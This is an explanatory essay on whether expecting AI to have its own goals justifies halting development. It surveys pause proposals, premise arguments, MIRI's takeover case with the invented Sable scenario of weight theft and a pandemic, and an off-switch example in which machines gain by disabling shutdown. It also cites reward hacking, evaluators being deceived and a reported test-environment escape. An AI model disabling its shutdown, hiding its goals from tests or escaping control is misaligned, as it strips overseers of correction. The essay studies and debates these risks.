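# Does the Belief That AI Will Have Its Own Goals Justify Halting Its Development?

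## What it means for AI to have its own goals, and what a halt would be

The debate over halting artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether companies and governments should stop building AI systems more capable than those already in use. It became a public controversy in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). By September 2026, several heads of leading AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown while other technology leaders resisted it, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

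People who want to halt AI development give several reasons, including lost jobs, propaganda and misuse by criminals. Many also expect advanced AI to be an agent, and expect some of its goals to be its own. An agent here is a system that pursues goals, though people often mean different things by the word. The expectation that AI will have its own goals supports a halt only when combined with several other claims.

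### Four senses of "AI agency"

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions over time, and it comes in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton divide it into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. By their account, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty already has a little agency.

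People use the word "goal" to mean four things, which an imaginary example can illustrate. Suppose a firm installs an AI assistant that reads its email, keeps its calendars and answers customers' requests.

The assistant is an agent in the weakest sense because its behaviour is goal-directed. A clerk asks it to arrange a meeting of six people before Friday, and it looks up their calendars, proposes Wednesday, and switches to Thursday when someone declines. According to Chai and Railton, most AI agents in use are of this kind, in that people specify the end goal and the system forms sub-goals and plans.

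People also call a system an agent when it works for long periods without supervision. The firm might let the assistant answer customers for a month without anyone approving its replies. The assistant's goal hasn't changed, but a mistake can now continue for weeks before anyone notices.

An unintended aim that the system acquired in training is a different matter. Engineers train such programs rather than writing them line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they run the system on many tasks, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If they scored the assistant on how many requests it closed, it might learn to close requests whether or not the customer had an answer, and so mark difficult complaints as settled.

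Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways this happens. In reward misspecification, the score itself is wrong. Developers rewarded a program in a boat-racing game for points, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right for the training situations, but the learned behaviour fails elsewhere. Researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, and it kept picking them up where there were no monsters. From here on, "goals of its own" means aims like these, which steer a system's behaviour but which its makers or users did not intend to give it. Alignment is the work of preventing such goals, so that an AI system pursues what its makers, or people generally, want it to.

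The strongest sense of agency involves a will or consciousness. The assistant would have a will if its aims were its own as a person's are, so that it could question whether closing requests was worth doing and give up that aim. It would be conscious if it had experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether agency requires either. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) contrasts two views. The standard view is that an agent must have mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its actions. The functional view is that agency is a matter of degree and begins with interaction, independence and adaptation. Some theorists go further than the standard view and tie agency to the organisation of living things, and two of them conclude that current language models are not agents at all.

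Much of this dispute need not be settled to decide whether to halt AI development. An assistant with no inner life could still bury complaints for a month. Bales and colleagues likewise note that the argument that AI might seize power does not assume that AI will become conscious, or acquire personhood or humanlike desires. A will might even make AI safer. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that a system able to reflect on its goals would seek ethical coherence, and so might abandon a harmful aim. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened others on a large scale without examining their goals in this way.

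### Policies from ordinary regulation to a full halt

Proposals for dealing with the danger differ in how much AI development they would stop. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Policy | What it restricts | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Harmful conduct and faulty products, under the kind of law that covers other industries | All AI development |
| Targeted governance | Particular systems, uses or risks | Development outside those areas |
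| Pacing | The speed at which capabilities grow, so that safety work can keep up | Development, more slowly |
| Conditional pause | Further development, once a named danger sign or capability appears | Everything until then |
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks | Existing systems and development below that level |
| Full halt | Development of more capable AI everywhere, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold | Use of existing systems |

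In the case of the office assistant, ordinary regulation might make the firm liable to customers whose complaints disappeared. A targeted rule might forbid any program to close a complaint without a person's approval. Neither measure would affect how fast the next generation of AI arrives.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In practice, it can come close to a halt. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares six possible rules, several of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two of the six are outright pauses. Another reserves minimum shares of a company's computing power for customers and for published safety research. In the group's example, these shares are 70 and 25 percent,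 which leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. Another rule caps the risk of catastrophe that a company may run each month.

A conditional pause begins only when a trigger is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal to link pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that AI companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This approach is attractive because nobody gives up anything until there is evidence of danger. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, rejects waiting because the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. The pause might therefore begin only after someone had already trained the dangerous system.

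The same uncertainty makes the two most severe policies, a ban on superintelligence and a halt, harder to distinguish. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In a statement of October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition on building it. If nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, enforcing that prohibition may require much the same controls as a halt.

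*The Closing Window* (2026) describes extensive controls that would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would make AI more capable. People could still run existing systems. The limits on research matter because better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI even under a cap on computing power, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The same paper adds that the restrictions would eventually end under most proposals of this kind, since a permanent stop would prevent the benefits of AI as well as the dangers.

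### The 2023 letter and later calls

The letter of 22 March 2023 called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that they were followed. More than 31,000 people signed, including, according to the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

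In the table's terms, this was a short halt at the frontier, together with a long list of ordinary regulation, including new authorities, audits and liability for harm. The text explicitly did not call for "a pause on AI development in general". Its concerns also went beyond agency to include propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, alongside the prospect of nonhuman minds that might replace people.

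Few people defended a six-month pause, even among those who feared AI. *Pause For Thought*, an essay about a 2023 debate on the subject, reports that none of the participants would argue for it, though many had signed the letter calling for it. One objection was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress would jump when it ended. Another was that the most careful companies would comply and fall behind the rest. Amodei adds that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, which left it unclear how anyone would have used the extra time. These objections are about whether a pause would help, not whether AI will have its own goals.

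The main calls to stop or slow AI from then until the autumn of 2026 were these:

- 22 March 2023: *Pause Giant AI Experiments*
- October 2025: *Statement on Superintelligence*
- November 2025: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*
- June 2026: Anthropic's call for an option to slow or pause, in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026)
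- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026)
- 4 September 2026: a letter from state lawmakers to the AI companies, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026)
- 12 September 2026: Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the occasion for Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026)
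- 30 November 2026: Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026)

### The argument in five premises

The route from "AI will have its own goals" to "development should stop" has five steps:

1. Advanced AI will have goals of its own.
2. These goals will conflict with ours.
3. AI will be able to act on them despite us.
4. No milder measure will suffice in time.
5. A halt can work, and it costs less than the risk.

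Premise 1 alone does not show that AI development should be halted. The system that kept collecting shields had, in a small way, a goal of its own. That was no reason to halt development, because the goal conflicted with nothing that mattered and the system could not act outside its game.

Premise 2 usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. For example, an assistant whose goal is to close requests can't close any after its owner switches it off, so staying in operation serves that goal, as it would almost any other. For premise 3, Bales and colleagues list three ways AI might gain power: it might far surpass human abilities, it might exist in vast numbers of cooperating copies, or people might hand it control because it is useful. Together, the first three premises describe a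 loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems they built.

Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Give premise 1 a chance of 0.9. Give premise 2 a chance of 0.7 if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 a chance of 0.6 if both of the others are true. The chance of all three is their product:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378

That is a danger of about 0.38. If somebody now proved premise 1 beyond doubt, the figure would rise only to 0.42.

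A 0.38 chance of disaster could still warrant a halt, given what is at stake, but that depends heavily on premises 4 and 5. If milder measures would remove 80 percent of the danger and a halt would remove 90 percent, choosing the halt lowers the chance of disaster by a further 0.378 × 0.1, or about 4 percentage points, and that gain has to justify stopping development everywhere. If milder measures would remove only 20 percent and a halt still 90 percent, the gain is 0.378 × 0.7, or about 26 points, even though the first three premises are just as likely as before. A halt that stopped only the careful developers could leave the world in more danger than the milder measures would.

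The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 percent. He also warned that people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the product. They may also underestimate how much the truth of one premise makes the next more likely. Estimates of this kind are lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true.

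The positions in the debate part at different steps:

- Supporters of a full halt accept all five premises.
- Those who think ordinary regulation is enough mostly dispute premise 1, because they see in AI no will of its own.
- Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes premise 2, arguing that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to make power-seeking AI a serious threat to humanity.
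- Supporters of a ban on autonomous agents dispute premise 4, since AI that cannot act by itself would remain available and, in their view, safe.
- Supporters of a ban on superintelligence alone also dispute premise 4, but draw the line at capability.
- People who think AI agents may have interests that count morally question the accounting in premise 5, which weighs only what humans stand to gain or lose.
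- Those who would slow down under conditions dispute premises 4 and 5; Amodei calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Even someone who wants to stop now may accept premise 5 only conditionally. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, replying to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to keep racing, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

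## The case for a halt: AI with its own goals would take control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept all five premises and would halt development now. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best-known case for a halt. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, and they want a treaty to shut down all research that could lead to one. *The Problem*, a separate essay they wrote with several colleagues, says that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon.

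### From training to takeover

The argument begins with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that engineers grow AI rather than design it. To build a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, and an algorithm adjusts those numbers over several months to fit trillions of words of text. The finished numbers, known as weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can read them and work out what it will do. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that they compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its genes will shape its behavior. Researchers at AI companies have said similar things about their own understanding. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work".

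MIRI argues that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to want things. The chess program Stockfish feels nothing, but it wants to win in the sense that it guards its pieces, lays traps and finds another plan when its opponent blocks the first. A system that has to finish a long project in an unpredictable world needs the same persistence. MIRI therefore considers solving problems over long periods almost the same as pursuing goals, and expects AI to look more goal-directed as companies make it better at long tasks.

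A persistent system would be dangerous only if developers couldn't choose its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't, and rely heavily on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans crave ice cream and other foods that harm them. A taste for sugar and fat led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. Similarly, training that rewards helpful and honest behaviour might leave a system with some other aim that happened to produce helpful behaviour during training. MIRI adds that developers are far from being able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, so they couldn't even make the mistake of people in stories who wish for the wrong thing and get exactly what they asked for.

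A superintelligence with an aim of this sort would come into conflict with people without hating them. In MIRI's example, an AI trying to move a ball up a hill treats a person in its path as it would treat a wall. Its makers might also stop the ball by switching the AI off or changing its goal, and people use resources that the AI could use. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to win any such conflict because it could think thousands of times faster than humans, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that nobody can now foresee. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Three chapters of the book tell an invented story in which an AI named Sable steals its own weights, runs a copy where nobody is watching, starts a pandemic and then improves itself into a superintelligence.

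Engineers normally make a technology safe by trying it out, watching what fails and repairing it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method stops working once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist correction if it tried. From then on, it must never try. Engineers can test their safety methods only on weaker AIs, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on one this powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose defects often show up only when it is far from Earth, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for every weakness. With AI, that opponent might be the system the engineers are trying to secure.

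Premise 4, that no milder measure will suffice in time, depends largely on this claim that engineers get only one try. If they get many tries, they can keep correcting systems with bad goals while development continues.

### An agent that nobody holds

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded and runs the non-profit ControlAI, warns governments against thinking of superintelligence as another dangerous technology that people control. Miotti points out that international security assumes people control the most dangerous weapons and decide when to take lives. Unlike a nuclear missile, a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, with no human in control of what it did. Miotti calls this the ultimate principal-agent problem, after the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests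 and not their own.

If superintelligence is an agent of this kind, countries lose the usual reason for an arms race, which is that the first to own a new weapon gains an advantage over the others. A country that built an agent nobody controls would gain nothing, since the agent would threaten that country too. Miotti concludes that no state has an interest in anyone, including itself, building it. This argument will persuade only governments that already accept the first three premises. A government that trusts its own engineers to align the system will still regard it as a weapon and want to have it first.

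Miotti asks for a ban on superintelligence, as did the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed safely and keep control, and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists several of the first signers, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan, Duchess of Sussex.

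Not all of these people signed because they expect AI to have its own goals. The statement's introduction mentions human extinction and loss of control, but also economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties. The signatories also disagree about what they asked for. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. The statement is good evidence of wide support for a conditional ban, but it does little to show support for the book's argument.

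### Two machines and an off switch

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want, but they don't find that reassuring. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro put forward in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed from 2012. Bostrom expected most agents to pursue their goals by the same means: protecting themselves, keeping those goals, improving their own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

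An invented example shows how this works. One machine searches for new prime numbers and finds 2 a month. Another plans routes for a shipping company and saves 30 tonnes of fuel a month. After one month, each machine's operators will either switch it off or let it run for ten months in all, with an even chance of each. Each machine could disable its off switch beforehand, but would lose half a month's work by doing so.

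| | Prime searcher | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 primes | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 300 = 165 tonnes |
| Disables the switch | 20 − 1 = 19 primes | 300 − 15 = 285 tonnes |

The two machines have unrelated goals and no fear of death, but each would achieve, on average, about 73 percent more of its goal by disabling the switch.

The result depends on the machine's abilities, task and goal. Suppose the attempt to disable the switch might fail, and that operators who notice it switch the machine off at once, before it has achieved anything. Disabling the switch is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 11/19, or about 58 percent, which favors the attempt for a system that can outwit its operators but not for a weak one. A machine also gains nothing from staying on longer if it can finish its whole task within a week, or if its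 developers managed to give it the goal of finding primes only for as long as its operators allow.

Showing that an AI would disable a switch also doesn't show that it would kill everyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends the pessimistic view, concedes that ordinary convergence is not enough. The convergence has to be catastrophic, meaning that a wide variety of goals must favour strategies that would kill all humans if the AI got the chance.

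### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with most goals would seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes what the earlier theorems assume. Soares, who co-wrote the book, published one with Benson-Tilsen in 2016. Their agent lives in a world of separate regions and moves resources between them under fixed rules. In 2021, Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves endlessly through a finite set of states, collects a reward in each, and gives later rewards less weight. To establish what holds for "most" goals, they shuffled the rewards among the states and considered how the result changed. These assumptions limit what the theorems can show about agents in general. Thorstad finds these theorems, among other defences of convergence, too weak.

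Tarsney drops many of these assumptions. An agent in this framework faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each plan it could follow produces a lottery, a list of the outcomes and their probabilities. The agent gains power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. It gives each outcome a value, or utility, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utilities at random under three conditions: the draw favours no outcome in advance, it rules out no pattern of utilities, and it has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything.

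Suppose such an agent must choose between two positions, and the larger offers every lottery that the smaller does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger. That choice can't leave the agent worse off, and for some utilities it leaves the agent better off. If the larger position improves on the smaller in every direction, so that the agent could always shift a little probability towards whatever it prefers, it will choose the larger with probability 1. It will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the larger position.

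Survival fits this pattern. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it has only one lottery available. An agent that survives can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it can choose many others. Information also fits, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

However, most real choices involve a trade-off, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes all but one of the outcomes should choose the veto, because it is then certain to get one it likes, compared with a 4/5 chance under the boost.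 An agent that cares about only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a 3/5 chance instead of 1/2. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

The difficulty shrinks when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with many strong rivals, like even the most powerful people today, has much less reason to seek such power. Tarsney's result therefore links premises 2 and 3, because the more easily an AI could take over, the more safely we can predict that it would want to.

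Tarsney does not claim to have shown that AI is likely to harm people. One agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way do compete for power, but Tarsney leaves the conditions for that to later work. The proof also does not cover agents that dislike power for its own sake.

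### How strong the tendency is

Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Gallow uses a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence* to distinguish between two claims that others treat as one, that power may be useful to an AI and that the AI would be rational to pursue it. The second does not follow from the first, because it also depends on the time and resources required, the risks, and what else the AI could do. If the AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind or hoarding resources would only delay the milk.

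Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated cases. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. It also tends to keep its present desires and to prefer options that allow more choices later.

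These biases can be slight. In one illustration with three options, Sia chooses the most predictable about 38 percent of the time and the least predictable 29 percent. Gallow compares this to asking people for a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but either answer is very unlikely.

Preferring to have more choices is also different from wanting to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. Most possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that only empirical work on the desires AI systems actually have can show how dangerous those systems are.

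Tarsney and Gallow both find that random agents lean towards keeping their options open. They reach different verdicts partly because they let the agent care about different things. Tarsney's agents value only final outcomes, so an agent that survives and does nothing gets exactly what a destroyed agent gets. Gallow lets his agent, Sia, care about the choice itself, so Sia might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize power. If the choice itself can matter, no position contains everything that another offers.

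Even the bias towards keeping one's goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it has, so rationality does not require it to keep its goals.

Random goals are a poor model of real ones. Bales and colleagues observe that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will shape the goals of future systems, and that only those goals matter for safety. Power-seeking could therefore be rarer than the proofs suggest, or more common, since people might deliberately train a system to acquire money or influence. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take the danger seriously, concede that the strength of convergence is unsettled. They add that it could depend on how people treat AI systems, because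 self-preservation becomes more urgent for them if people constantly destroy and replace them and frustrate their goals.

The formal work therefore supports only a modest version of premise 2 (that AI's goals will conflict with ours) and gives no grounds for MIRI's figure of 90 percent. But even a modest tendency may justify alarm. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

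### Stories and evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book argues with parables where it should offer evidence. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. In the chapter that explains why AI will have the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but find almost no research on real systems. They argue that a theory of how current training methods work should predict something about current AI. They say millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

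Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is little evidence of an AI's goals, since developers trained the systems until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anyone's friendliness in the same way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

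The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from long experience that almost no colleagues are poisoners, whereas nobody has experience of superintelligence. Still, Barnett et al. are right that we have little reason to believe a theory if friendly and hostile behaviour both count as evidence for it.

In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence from real systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattery of users. They take these cases to reveal alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it does little to weaken the case for a halt. Premise 2 requires only that the system's goals conflict with ours, and human-like ambition or dishonesty in a system far more capable than any human would satisfy it.

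The objection that the theory can't be refuted holds for its central prediction, because people would have to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI to observe what it does. The objection is weaker for the theory's other predictions. MIRI predicts that AI will become more persistent as it gets better at long tasks, and better at deceiving its evaluators as it becomes more capable, and researchers can test both predictions on existing systems.

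Barnett and colleagues also argue against the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. By contrast, the training algorithm adjusts every weight in the network directly. They think this is closer to how a person learns, and people often learn what others teach them. For example, someone who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will almost certainly come to agree. Kraus adds that no engineer oversaw evolution, whereas AI developers can stop training, examine the system, devise new tests and make changes.

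These differences undercut the book's claim that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours no matter how developers train it, but they don't show that training reliably works. Direct adjustment also produced the programs that circled for points in a boat race and collected useless shields.

### Whether there is only one try

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist and AI that is too strong to stop. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, but it could not easily take over the world either. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, where it resists control in some circumstances but not others, and people can observe problems and correct them. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed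 it.

The authors answer the point about gradual progress by comparing AI to dragons. If people try to enslave young dragons, it makes little difference how fast the dragons grow, because the adults will act together to kill their captors. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can learn anything about safety from animals that don't exist. Kraus reports a more serious reply, that an AI which engineers can safely test is working under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Trusting the tests would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it had passed tests on Earth. Kraus finds no clear reason in the book to expect such a sharp divide between the two conditions. The authors may expect a sudden jump like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, but that is far from certain.

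The speed of progress may matter less here than whether developers can see failures. A long middle period helps much more if systems with bad goals reveal them while still weak than if they learn to hide them. MIRI fears that penalising dangerous-looking reasoning in training will hide that reasoning and deprive developers of the warning. A series of apparently successful repairs would then look much the same whether developers had removed the problem or concealed it.

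### Whether it would win, and what would happen first

Kraus argues that the case for doom leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

Kraus argues that people could make a takeover like Sable's harder by strengthening each obstacle it gets past in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. AI companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could check everything a more capable one writes for signs of malice. Kraus adds that even a very intelligent system might need years of experiments to invent new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would learn far more from existing data than humans do, and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

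By then there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might defend people. The authors answer that we would not know how to keep any of them on our side, and that they might cooperate with one another and leave us out. Cappelen and colleagues are less sure. They think humanity might survive with a share of the world's resources if aligned and misaligned AIs bargained, but that its chances could be much worse if the AIs fought. They also doubt that AI could be deterred as states deter one another, because deterrence requires rivals of roughly comparable power.

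The story also assumes that the world barely reacts. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Kraus called this implausible in December 2025, and events have borne that out. When a proof made with AI arrived in November 2026, the heads of leading companies had already called for a coordinated slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares expect public alarm to achieve little because they think humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus answers that such a broad claim would need its own book.

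Kraus still does not dismiss the danger. Nobody has settled the three questions in the sceptics' favour either, and even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### Why its supporters reject milder measures

Those who want a halt or a ban object to the alternatives. Miotti considers two that the American government used in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. One was voluntary reviews before companies release a model. The other was export controls, which barred foreigners from using Mythos. Both treat AI as a dangerous tool. Export controls, for example, restrict who may use a system, which is little help if the system acts for itself.

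Reviews have another weakness if the AI has its own goals. MIRI compares testing an AI to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. An AI capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

Miotti gives two reasons why more alignment research will not be enough on its own. First, capabilities are growing much faster than the understanding needed to control them. Second, even if a scientist found the solution, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. The second reason holds however easy alignment turns out to be, but it supports binding everyone to the same rules, which could be milder than a ban.

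Kraus thinks the best reason for hope is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it could help researchers see inside a system, but reply that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They think an AI able to work out the solution by itself would already be too intelligent to trust, and that people could not tell which of its proposals were right. Kraus considers this too confident. Near-future systems might be capable enough to produce useful ideas but still safe enough to use, and each generation could then help to secure the next. If so, pacing or a conditional pause might achieve the purpose of a halt while giving up less.

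A conditional pause would still depend on a timely warning, and supporters of a ban doubt that one will come. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Building advanced AI currently takes rare chips and data centres that use as much power as small cities, so other countries can see who is doing it. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to change that, possibly within a few years. A government that had waited for proof of danger might then be unable to find the people it needed to stop.

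## The case for ordinary regulation: AI has no will to fear

Many people who prefer ordinary regulation to a halt think that talk of rogue AI misdescribes the danger. Some argue that a computer has only the goals people give it. Others argue that a language model can't question its plans, and so can't make them its own. Still others grant that AI may act against its makers' intentions, but hold that companies and governments can control it with much the same methods they use for other technologies.

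People who fear AI can also favour regulation. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urges readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

### Machines that wait for instructions

In July 2026 Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, answered Miotti's call for a treaty in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. Kaplan denies premise 1, that advanced AI will have goals of its own. He argues that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions, and that a superintelligent AI would just sit and wait for someone to tell it what to do. In his view, a system that does something else has failed to carry out its user's intentions, which is a bug and not a goal. His example is the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment that month and into the systems of another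 company, Hugging Face, but then finished its assigned task and reported the results. The National's editorial on the same incident, *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026), also described the systems as behaving exactly as people had designed them to.

Miotti's argument, as Kaplan reads it, also assumes that AI will overtake human intelligence and then improve itself without limit. Kaplan rejects both ideas. He considers intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty, so there is no definite point at which a machine overtakes humans. Passing the bar exam does not make a program fit to practise law. He also argues that self-improvement has limits. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but nobody can deliver the page before someone requests it.

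These points do little to weaken the case for a halt. A limit on improvement may lie far above human ability, as it does in chess. And one reader objected in a comment on Kaplan's essay that, whatever intelligence is, AI keeps getting better at programming, mathematics and much else.

Kaplan wants governments to limit what people may do with AI and set clear standards, as they did for railways, aviation and nuclear energy. He also wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. This goes further than limiting uses, because the experts could keep a system off the market by refusing to approve it.

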